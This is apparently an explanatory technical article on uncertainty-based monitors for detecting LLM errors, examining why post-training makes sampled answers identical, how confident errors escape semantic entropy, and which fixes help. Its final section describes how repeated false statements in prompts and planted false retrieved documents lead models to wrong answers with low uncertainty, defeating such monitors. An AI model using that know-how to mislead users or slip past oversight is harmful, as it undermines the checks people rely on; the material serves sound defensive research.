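Another option is to use the base model, since it was well calibrated before post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the assistant's confidence without changing any parameters. In the simplest version, the monitor uses teacher forcing to score the assistant's answer with the base model.

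This needs no labelled answers, but the base model's good calibration applies to the answers it would give itself. Suppose the base model gives 55% to one answer and 30% to another, and the assistant chooses the second. If the assistant is usually right when the two models disagree, 30% is far too low. The monitor will then raise false alarms on the questions that post-training taught the assistant to answer better.

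The method is also harder to apply when the assistant reasons before answering. If the monitor includes that reasoning in the text it gives to the base model, the base model will assign the final answer a probability close to 1, just as the assistant does. If the monitor leaves the reasoning out, the base model may assign a low probability to a correct answer to a hard problem, because it couldn't have reached that answer in one step. The method is therefore best suited to short factual questions, and to open models whose developers have released the base version as well as the assistant.

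## When training removes the differences between samples

Post-training can make all the sampled answers to a question mean the same thing. Semantic entropy depends only on how the answers divide into groups by meaning, so it is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The share of questions on which this happens is called the single-cluster rate.

A model should always give the same answer about a fact it has learned well, so a high rate of identical answers is a problem only when those answers are wrong.

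### How a slight preference becomes a fixed answer

Like rewards for correctness, preference training can push a model towards a single answer, even when people barely prefer it to another. In an example from *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), people like two of three possible answers almost equally, but a model trained only to maximize reward always gives the slightly preferred one.

Developers usually soften this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

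p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives two dates 50% each, the rewards differ by 0.3, and β is 0.1. After training, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, so the date with the higher reward rises to 95%. The chance that ten samples all give the same date goes from 0.2% to 62%, although the model has learned nothing about which date is right.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that raters tend to favour answers that were already likely under the base model, even among equally correct ones. Preference training can therefore make the most likely answer even more likely.

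### Liu's measurements

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured the single-cluster rate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. On the first 200 questions, the rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6. On all 790 questions, the rate was 40% with one clustering method and 79% with another.

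The 40% comes from comparing spelling. Two answers go into one group if they share enough pairs of neighbouring letters. The 79% comes from comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Semantic entropy normally uses an entailment test instead. When Liu applied that test to the 200 questions, only 6% to 9% of them had all their answers in one group, compared with 28.5% by spelling. Liu explains this by saying that the entailment test separates answers that make the same point with different supporting details, which is plausible.

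Still, the choice of grouping method can change the result greatly. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a rate of 1.0% on 200 questions when samples were grouped by spelling, but on 50 questions the rate was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. The number of groups per question was also almost uncorrelated between the two embedding models (0.03). Liu treats this as a sign of robustness, but two good measures of the same property should agree on which questions have it.

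The rate by spelling also depends on answer length. Liu's main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. Raising the limit to 200 tokens on 50 questions lowered the rate from 32% to 8%.

On the single-cluster questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 and mean token entropy had 0.603. Semantic entropy is zero for every one of these questions, so its AUROC must be 0.500, because AUROC counts each tied pair as half. Any score that is even slightly informative would therefore do better than semantic entropy here.

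Token entropy only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. Liu reports several AUROCs for it on TruthfulQA as a whole, from 0.490 to 0.599, depending on the experiment and the labels. In half of the 24 question categories, entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It did better on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.724, but response length reached 0.849 on the same task.

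Identical samples are also not the main reason that semantic entropy failed on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was only 0.572 on questions where the samples differed. The AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.512 with the entailment test, even though that test found several groups on more than 90% of questions. TruthfulQA is hard for any uncertainty score because misconceptions tend to produce confident errors.

This is one author's work on open models of up to 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The labels come from a 3-billion-parameter judge that agreed with the reference answers 77% of the time. The reference list also contains mistakes, including one paper listed twice under different authors. The finding that post-training made Qwen3-14B's answers more alike is convincing, but the exact rates are not a good guide to other models.

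### Which stage of training is responsible

Liu also followed two model families, Zephyr and Tulu-3, through training. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO). Tulu-3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B, and its last stage combines DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

| Stage | Zephyr: single-cluster rate | Zephyr: average groups | Tulu-3: single-cluster rate | Tulu-3: average groups |
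|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is the cause, but the evidence is weak, because Zephyr's rates amount to 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200. The average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO, and in Tulu-3 it rose slightly in the last stage.

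Karouzos, Tan and Aletras provide better evidence in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured their variety by how far apart their embeddings were. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

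| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's samples lost most of their variety before any preference training. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider mix. Turning off the Think version's reasoning did not restore the variety.

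Some of the lost variety was wrong answers that the model no longer gives. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the Think version on 93%. A monitor is no less effective when errors disappear, but it works less well when the remaining errors become identical.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this more directly by calculating how strongly the errors of separate samples correlate. In its main estimates, preference training raised the correlation by 0.24 and 0.28. Those estimates come from Tulu models, the family in which Liu found that samples almost never all fell into one cluster. Samples can therefore share errors even when they rarely form a single cluster. Both preference training and supervised fine-tuning on narrow data can make answers more alike.

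Training can also leave answers too varied. Skobelev and colleagues divided how often two answers from a model match by how often two answers from people match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and one below 1 means they are too varied. On opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of the code, answers from two Gemma models were too alike and answers from two Qwen models were too varied.

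Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved all four models' ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Small datasets were riskier, and on one survey a model that started close to the human level reached a ratio of 2.2 before recovering with more examples. In an experiment with artificial languages, small models trained from scratch on very little data were too varied instead. These tests didn't measure error detection, but a monitor based on sampling would probably raise more false alarms on a model whose answers vary too much.

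### Commercial models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4, two other OpenAI models and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions. Depending on the dataset, for between 39% and 99% of the questions with wrong answers, all the sampled answers fell into a single cluster. On GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62.

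Part of the problem was the grouping, which again used embeddings. The researchers also computed a version of entropy directly from the similarities between answers, without sorting them into groups. On GPT-5.4, this raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques. The samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. For instance, two amounts of money that differ by one digit probably have very similar embeddings.

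Pawar and colleagues also tried a token score that combines the average token entropy with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. On GPT-5.4, its AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.81, even though the API returned only one log-probability per token. The score uses the same samples, so it adds little computation wherever log-probabilities are available, but it misses many errors. Among wrong answers whose samples formed a single cluster, 21% to 56% scored lower than the typical right answer.

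### Using the raw scores

Softmax discards some information when it turns raw scores into probabilities. Raw scores of 12 and 8 for two tokens give probabilities of 98% and 2%, and so do scores of 22 and 18. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that the overall level is informative, because raw scores tend to be higher on material the model has seen often in training. Their method samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and scores the group that contains the user's answer:

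U = −(1/n) × Σ (average raw score of the tokens in each answer in the group)

Here n is the number of samples, including those outside the group, and a higher U means more doubt. If all ten samples agree and their average raw score is 20, U is −20. If only six agree, with the same average, U is −12. U therefore depends on both agreement and the raw scores, so it can still vary when every sample agrees.

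The table shows the results on TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ERNIE is a model from Baidu.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, single-cluster questions | Wrong answers among single-cluster questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
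| ERNIE-21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

On single-cluster questions, Semantic Energy averages 0.634, 13 points above the automatic 0.500. Liu misreads this as a 13% improvement, to about 0.565, and concludes that token entropy does as well at 0.603. The Semantic Energy and token entropy results also come from different questions and models.

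Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy, so their results don't show whether raw scores do better than ordinary log-probabilities. They also acknowledge a theoretical weakness: the method relies on the overall level of the raw scores, but training doesn't directly set that level, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. Using the method requires an open-weight model, because commercial APIs return log-probabilities at most, not raw scores.

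### Training for variety

Another fix is to train the model to vary its answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. They fine-tuned models on several paraphrases of each correct answer. In a second stage, they used DPO to train them to prefer a varied list of paraphrases to a repetitive one.

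The idea behind using paraphrases with the same meaning is that a model that has learned a fact can reword it without changing it, while a model that is guessing will change the content along with the wording. Asked about the colour of the Denver Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, one model answered "Orange" nine times, but the correct answer is white. After the training, its nine answers included deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. They were still wrong, but semantic entropy could now flag them.

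On TriviaQA, the full two-stage method raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning, with one answer per question, reached 0.803. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the full method gained 4.9 points and ordinary fine-tuning gained 2.4, so about half of the benefit did not come from variety.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on LLaMA-3.2-3B by 4.6 points on real Google searches and 4.9 on TriviaQA. They link such gains to answers becoming *more* uniform in length. A consistent format may make answers easier to group correctly, although prompting the model for short answers did not produce the same gains.

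Training for variety also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, from 58.8% to 52.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it further, to 48.0%. Better error detection isn't worth having if the model makes many more errors. Using DPO alone kept accuracy at 58.8% and still reached an AUROC of 0.807, which makes it the better choice in this case.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature is easier to try, but it helps only if the model still gives some probability to another answer. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance that ten samples all agree from 90% to 63%. If the answer's probability starts at 99.99%, that chance is still 98% at the higher temperature.

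In Liu's test on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* reports that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between errors from 0.85 to 0.54 without hurting accuracy. Even then, a set of samples was equivalent to at most 1.72 independent samples.

More variety between samples doesn't necessarily improve detection, because right answers vary more too. In the tests by Li and colleagues with three extra samples, the original models' average AUROC was 0.712 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.710 at 1.0, and 0.704 at 1.2. Individual results changed much more. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a temperature of 1.0 raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.767, almost matching the 0.769 of the best specially trained version at that temperature. It therefore makes sense to try a few temperatures on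 labelled questions before training a model.

Changing the temperature of the extra samples doesn't necessarily change how the API calculates token scores. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's API and vLLM, a program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1, whatever the sampling temperature. Builders who use GPT-6.2 can't change the temperature.

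### Rewording the question

Any model accepts a reworded question. The monitor can ask five versions of a question, sample two answers to each, and compute semantic entropy over all ten. This catches errors that depend on the wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that an equivalent phrasing corrects from wrong answers that recur under every phrasing. (It calls the recurring kind "confabulation", the opposite of the usage here.)

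Post-training may make rewording the prompt less useful for flagging fabricated answers. In an example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), two versions of Llama3-8B made the same error on a medical test. The base model's answer changed with the wording of the prompt, but the instruction-tuned model repeated the wrong answer every time.

The paraphrases must also have exactly the same meaning as the original question. "When did the bridge open?" is not a paraphrase of "When was the bridge built?", and a model that answers both correctly may give two different years, which would cause the monitor to flag a correct answer. Developers can measure how often this happens by testing the monitor on paraphrases of questions that the model reliably answers correctly.

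### A quick test

A builder can check for the problem with about 200 real questions:

1. Sample ten answers to each question with the monitor's own settings. Five may be enough, since Liu's rate was 42% with five samples and 40% with ten.
2. Group the answers with the monitor's own method and calculate the single-cluster rate. Read about 20 of the single clusters to make sure that the method has not merged different names, dates or amounts.
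3. Label the answers that users would see as right or wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones belong to questions with a single cluster.
4. On those single-cluster questions alone, calculate the AUROC of a token score, if log-probabilities are available.

The count in the third step is more useful than Liu's rule, which is to distrust sampling if the single-cluster rate is above 5%. That rule is too simple, because a model that answered every question correctly and consistently would have a rate of 100%. Suppose instead that 50 of the 200 answers are wrong and that 20 of those 50 have a single cluster. Semantic entropy can then catch at most 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%, unless the monitor flags every answer.

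If few wrong answers have samples that form a single cluster, the builder can keep semantic entropy as it is. If many do, the fourth step shows whether a token score could find some of them, though that step needs more labels to be reliable. With 20 wrong answers and 60 right ones, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance.

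## Errors the model is sure of

Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and changed it back in September 2022. A language model trained on text from 2018 would give "Astana" the same high probability throughout, so its log-probability, token entropy and semantic entropy would stay the same while the answer went from right to wrong and back to right. Any score computed only from the model's own distribution has this limit, because it measures how strongly the model favors an answer, while the answer's truth depends on facts outside the model.

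The scores miss confident errors. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* study, Farquhar said that the method would not catch mistakes a model makes consistently, and warned that AI is most dangerous when its harmful behaviour is "confident and systematic". Such errors can come from misconceptions in the training text, preference training that makes all the samples alike, or false documents in the prompt.

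### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also be sure of a wrong answer when it has learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in trivia questions and real Google searches, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B:

1. They asked each question six times, once with the most probable token at every step and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly every time.
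2. They put those questions into a new framing. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, Alice asks the questions and Bob, who only needs to pass a test, tries his best. The second framing contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They collected the wrong answers that the new framing produced, leaving out near misses such as synonyms.
4. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that token and the runner-up, and semantic entropy.

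The threshold for each measure was the one that misplaced the fewest answers, counting both wrong answers above it and right answers below it. It was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the natural mix, right answers are far more common, so the best threshold would have been lower and more wrong answers would have passed.

Even so, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, whichever of the three measures was used. Certainty in wrong answers was higher for instruction-tuned models. With the child's framing, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty in wrong answers was also at least as high for Gemma 2 27B as for the smaller 9B version.

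Any threshold misses some errors, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are more than noise. The overlap between the two framings is better evidence. With confidence measured by token probability, the instruction-tuned Mistral made a confident error in both framings on 36% of the trivia questions where it made one in at least one framing. Random sets of its errors, the same size as the sets of confident errors, overlapped by only 8%.

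Because these errors come from the framing, a monitor might catch some of them by prompting the model again with only the question, plainly worded. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly would keep the framing that caused the mistake. Simhi and colleagues didn't test prompting again with the plain question.

In a follow-up paper, *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues put the share at 9% to 43%. They also tested whether the models had learned the right answers. To do this, they used steering, which means changing a model's internal state as it writes. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it had always got wrong.

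Both studies leave out errors that come from missing or false knowledge. If a model has learned a wrong date, its certainty is easy to explain, and the researchers wanted cases where it isn't. Their percentages therefore cover only wrong answers to questions the model could otherwise answer. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 30 of them to such questions, and 20% of those 30 are confident. That makes 6 confident errors, but the other 70 wrong answers could include 5 more or 50 more, and neither study gives any way to tell.

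### How often wrong answers repeat

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) counted errors regardless of cause. They sampled three answers to each question and called the result an error only if all three were wrong. They classed an error as hard to detect if at least two of the wrong answers were the same. They tested four models on three sets of factual questions. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its tokens gradually instead of writing from left to right.

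The table shows the range across the three sets, first with answers grouped by shared words and then with the entailment test that semantic entropy normally uses.

| Model | Hard to detect, by shared words | Hard to detect, by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

Disagreement between the samples separated the hard errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for the other errors. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition almost guarantees this gap, because an error counts as hard when the samples agree. They therefore also measured how much the full responses varied in vocabulary and meaning. The AUROC was still 0.08 to 0.29 lower for the hard errors in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

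However, two matching answers out of three is a lenient standard. If a model gives one particular wrong answer half the time and never repeats any other, its errors will meet that standard 50% of the time, although ten samples would show plenty of variation. Requiring all three answers to be wrong also excludes questions that the model sometimes gets right, and its samples disagree on those questions. Some of the repeated "errors" are refusals. In the paper's example for Llama, the model replies three times that it can't determine the religion of St George's Cathedral. The entailment test has the opposite fault of separating answers that differ only in detail. So neither column is a good estimate of how many errors a monitor that takes ten samples would miss, but the difference between Dream and the other three models is too large to come from the method alone.

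### Consistency and correctness

*Rethinking Hallucinations* tested whether detection scores follow correctness or consistency. It gave 16 open models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, multiple-choice questions in several versions, with the options or examples reordered or the wording changed. An answer counted as consistent if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. For each model, the study averaged four scores, including perplexity, entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT, separately for right and wrong answers and for consistent and inconsistent ones. It then checked whether the averages differed reliably across the 16 models.

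With three benchmarks and four scores, there were 12 tests of each kind. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only 6, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA. The scores clearly followed consistency more closely than correctness, but the paper's conclusion that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness is too strong. Half of the correctness tests did find a difference, and averaging over each model's answers discards much of the information in a score.

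The share of errors that stay the same when the prompt changes depends on the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, but far more changed with the prompt on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time on Med-HALT, but reordering the options changed the older model's choice on 61% of the questions and the newer model's on only 31%. A monitor that looks for inconsistency would find much less of it in the newer model.

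### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, one mistake can lead to another. If a model names the wrong university for a scientist, its next sentence may name a supervisor who worked there. *Reliability Scales Inversely* measured how often unsupported claims follow one another in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. Claude, with access to web search, labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The table covers only answers with both kinds of claim, which reduces the effect of some topics being harder than others.

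| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models make fewer errors, but their errors come in clusters. The clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a passage about someone's obscure early career may contain several facts in a row that are hard to get right.

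The study therefore also tested changing the models' token probabilities as they wrote. A larger model from the same family scored the candidate tokens. Where its scores differed sharply from the writing model's, the software lowered the probability of tokens for which the difference was far from average. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The best setting for each model was chosen after the results were in, so the true effect is probably smaller. The opposite change brought no improvement in four of the six models, which suggests that the effect is real.

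A second test is less convincing. The intervention was applied only between two consecutive fabrications, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. But the study selected these cases because the second claim was fabricated, so writing the passage again without the intervention would have fixed many of them. For Qwen3-8B, only half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are also unsupported, so rewriting alone might have fixed about half, compared with the 33% to 39% fixed by the intervention.

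Token entropy is a poor signal of these later errors. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim, jumped to 1.39 at the start of the claim, and then settled at 0.63. The increase shrank by half in less than one token. A monitor that scores each claim separately could flag the first mistake and miss the ones built on it.

The study also scored unsupported claims with its claim-level version of semantic entropy, based on 25 sampled responses. The scores were 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first one in an answer. There were also nearly four times as many of these later fabrications. The paper takes this as evidence that such detectors are blind to them, but the test has two weaknesses:

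- The 25 responses are fresh answers to the original prompt. They don't show how much the model would vary if it continued from its own mistake.
- The score is zero when none of the 25 responses supports or contradicts the claim. An invented detail that depends on an earlier invention will often be missing from every fresh response, and it then gets the lowest possible score although no sample supports it. Counting the samples that support the claim would avoid this.

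The study doesn't compare these scores with those of true claims either, so it gives no AUROC for the later errors. A builder can still use the clustering by lowering the threshold for claims that follow a flagged one.

### When detection is possible in theory

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any automatic detector could work in principle. They treat a possible world as a set of true statements. The detector has a numbered list of possible worlds and can check which statements are true in each, but isn't told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and each one appears eventually. It can also check whether the model would output a given statement. At each step, it guesses whether the model ever outputs a false statement, and it succeeds if its guesses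 are correct from some point on, however late.

They prove this is possible exactly when someone could work out the real world from true statements alone, which earlier research had shown is usually impossible. True statements rule out any world in which one of them is false, but not a world in which they are all true and other things are true as well.

Suppose that either every statement in an endless list is true or only a finite number are, and that the model outputs them all. An adversary can repeat the true statements already shown until the detector decides that there are no others and that the model must be producing falsehoods. The adversary then reveals new true statements until the detector changes its mind, and repeats the trick forever. (The paper gives a different example, the multiples of an unknown whole number, but detection is possible there. The greatest common divisor of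 the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the unknown number.)

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible. The detector reports a problem as soon as the model would output a statement labelled false. Every false statement eventually gets a label, so the detector eventually catches any false statement the model would output. But it recognizes only falsehoods that an expert has already labelled.

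The theory assumes clean data, unlimited computation and a model that answers no prompts. It also concerns whether a model ever produces falsehoods, while a runtime monitor has to judge one answer at a time. Karbasi and colleagues represent the model as a set of statements without probabilities, so their theorems don't apply directly to uncertainty scores. The theory is still useful to builders because it shows that labelled errors contain information that no number of correct examples can replace.

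### Asking other models

A second model with different training may not make the same mistake as the first. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) split about 40 samples per question between several models, took the most common answer and computed semantic entropy over all the samples. They compared this with taking every sample from a single model. They drew the groups from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks, mostly multiple-choice tests.

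Across 586 panels of strong, evenly matched models, the panel's AUROC was on average 1.84% higher than its best member's and 5.63% higher than its median member's. These are relative gains, so an AUROC of 0.80 would rise to about 0.815 or 0.845. The comparison with the median member is more relevant to a builder who doesn't know in advance which model will do best. Of these panels, 92% beat their best member. The share was 81% for panels chosen only for strength and 68% for panels chosen only for being evenly matched, because weak members often disagree with correct answers. Panels can also cost less than sampling the most expensive member 40 times.

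Those averages cover all errors. The results of Darshan and colleagues allow a rough check on the confident ones, because LLaDA and Dream answered the same 600 questions. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275 of them. Dream gave at least one right answer to 27 of those 275 and a mixture of wrong answers to another 181. For example, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times it was asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Comparing the two models would therefore have cast doubt on at least 208 (76%) of the errors that LLaDA repeated.

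Comparing LLaDA's answers with Dream's would also have raised false alarms. LLaDA gave at least one right answer on 219 questions, and on 25 of those (11%) all three of Dream's answers were wrong. Dream's answers vary unusually often, so a different second model might expose fewer errors.

A panel of models doesn't help when all of them have learned the same misconception. Voting can make things worse on an obscure topic if one model has learned the right answer and the others outvote it. Till and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stronger or more confident models.

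### Documents and labelled errors

Retrieved documents add facts the model may never have learned. *Rethinking Hallucinations* also gave its models Wikipedia passages found by keyword search, and they made fewer errors. The two benchmarks in this test were built from Wikipedia, so the search had an unusually good chance of finding the right passage. Many of the remaining errors changed from consistent to inconsistent, because rewording a question made the search return different passages.

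This inconsistency is bad for users but could help a monitor, since an error that the model used to repeat may now vary across rewordings. This works only if the monitor runs a new search for each rewording, because reusing the first set of passages removes this source of variation.

A classifier trained on labelled errors can use signs other than uncertainty. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a probe specifically on confident errors, and it outperformed general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%. Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on how and when their two diffusion models settled on each token. On the hard errors, it had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 to 0.52 for disagreement between samples on the same models. So a classifier can detect some of the errors that a model repeats, but an AUROC of 0.60 is only a little better than chance. Both methods require an open-weight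 model.

### Are arbitrary errors still a large share?

People often defend uncertainty scores by arguing that many errors are arbitrary, so catching those is worthwhile even if the monitor misses the rest. Results from Darshan and colleagues support this for small open models. Depending on the model and dataset, 23% to 84% of errors had no repeated answer when the researchers grouped answers by shared words, and 44% to 93% had none when they used the entailment test.

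The share has a direct effect on how well a monitor works, because the overall AUROC is an average of the figures for the two groups of errors. If h is the share of hard errors, then

AUROC = h × AUROC(hard) + (1 − h) × AUROC(other)

For LLaDA on trivia questions, this gives 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96 = 0.61. For Dream on PopQA, which includes questions on obscure subjects, it gives 0.16 × 0.44 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.74. Dream's monitor does better mainly because fewer of Dream's errors repeat.

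The defence is weaker for newer commercial models. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, which included GPT-5.4, the samples for a wrong answer often all fell in one cluster, although the grouping method accounted for part of this. Till and colleagues suspect that stronger models guess less randomly and so repeat their mistakes more often. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so anyone building on one of them has to measure the share of such errors directly.

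A monitor also changes which errors users see. Suppose that half of 100 wrong answers are arbitrary and half are confident, and that the monitor catches 80% of the arbitrary ones and 10% of the confident ones. Users then see 55 errors, 45 of them confident. A user who checks one of those 45 by asking again will usually get the same wrong answer.

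## Misleading input, tampering and training on the signal

People can change a monitor's scores in three ways. Users and people who write retrieved documents control the model's input. Anyone who can edit the parameters can alter the model itself. Developers can accidentally spoil the scores by training the model on the same measure of confidence that the monitor uses.

### False statements in the prompt

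In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) ran an early test of misleading text. They started with 1,000 trivia questions and kept the ones that each of four models could answer. They then put a false statement, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey", before each question and repeated the statement up to ten times. For comparison, they tried an unrelated statement. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

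| Model | Nothing added | Unrelated statement | False statement once | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 86.6% | 51.6% | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.9% | 73.4% | 35.9% | 23.1% | 15.8% |

When the prompt asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of just the exact one, accuracy after ten repetitions rose to 81.0% for GPT-4o but only to 30.1% for Mistral.

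Fastowski and Kasneci report that uncertainty rose by up to 56.6% when false information led a model to a wrong answer, but as they repeated the false statement, all four models became less uncertain about their wrong answers. In the extreme case, uncertainty fell to 52.8% below its level on the original prompts. These averages cover different sets of questions, because ten repetitions produce wrong answers to more questions than one does. Unrelated statements generally caused the most uncertainty, so high uncertainty doesn't indicate a false statement either. They conclude that uncertainty is not a suitable way to detect this kind of attack.

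A calculation with invented numbers shows why uncertainty can rise and then fall. Suppose a model gives Kubrick a probability of 99% and Hitchcock 1%, and each false statement multiplies the odds of Hitchcock by 30.

| False statements | Probability of "Hitchcock" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.06 nats |
| 1 | 23% | 0.54 nats |
| 2 | 90% | 0.32 nats |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.02 nats |

Entropy is highest when the two answers have similar probabilities. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats would flag only the prompt with one false statement, where the model is still right 77% of the time. After three false statements, the model gives the wrong answer with lower entropy than it originally gave the right one. More sampling doesn't help, because every sample comes from the same prompt.

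### False documents

Retrieved documents can have a stronger effect, because the model is usually instructed to rely on them. An answer copied from a false document is wrong even though it has a source to support it.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three open models questions with no document, a correct document or a false one. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the false documents, which were plausible and pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers sampled 15 answers per question in each condition. With correct documents, the models answered most questions correctly in nearly all samples. With false ones, they answered a large share of questions incorrectly in nearly all samples. If those wrong samples repeat the document's answer, their semantic entropy is close to zero.

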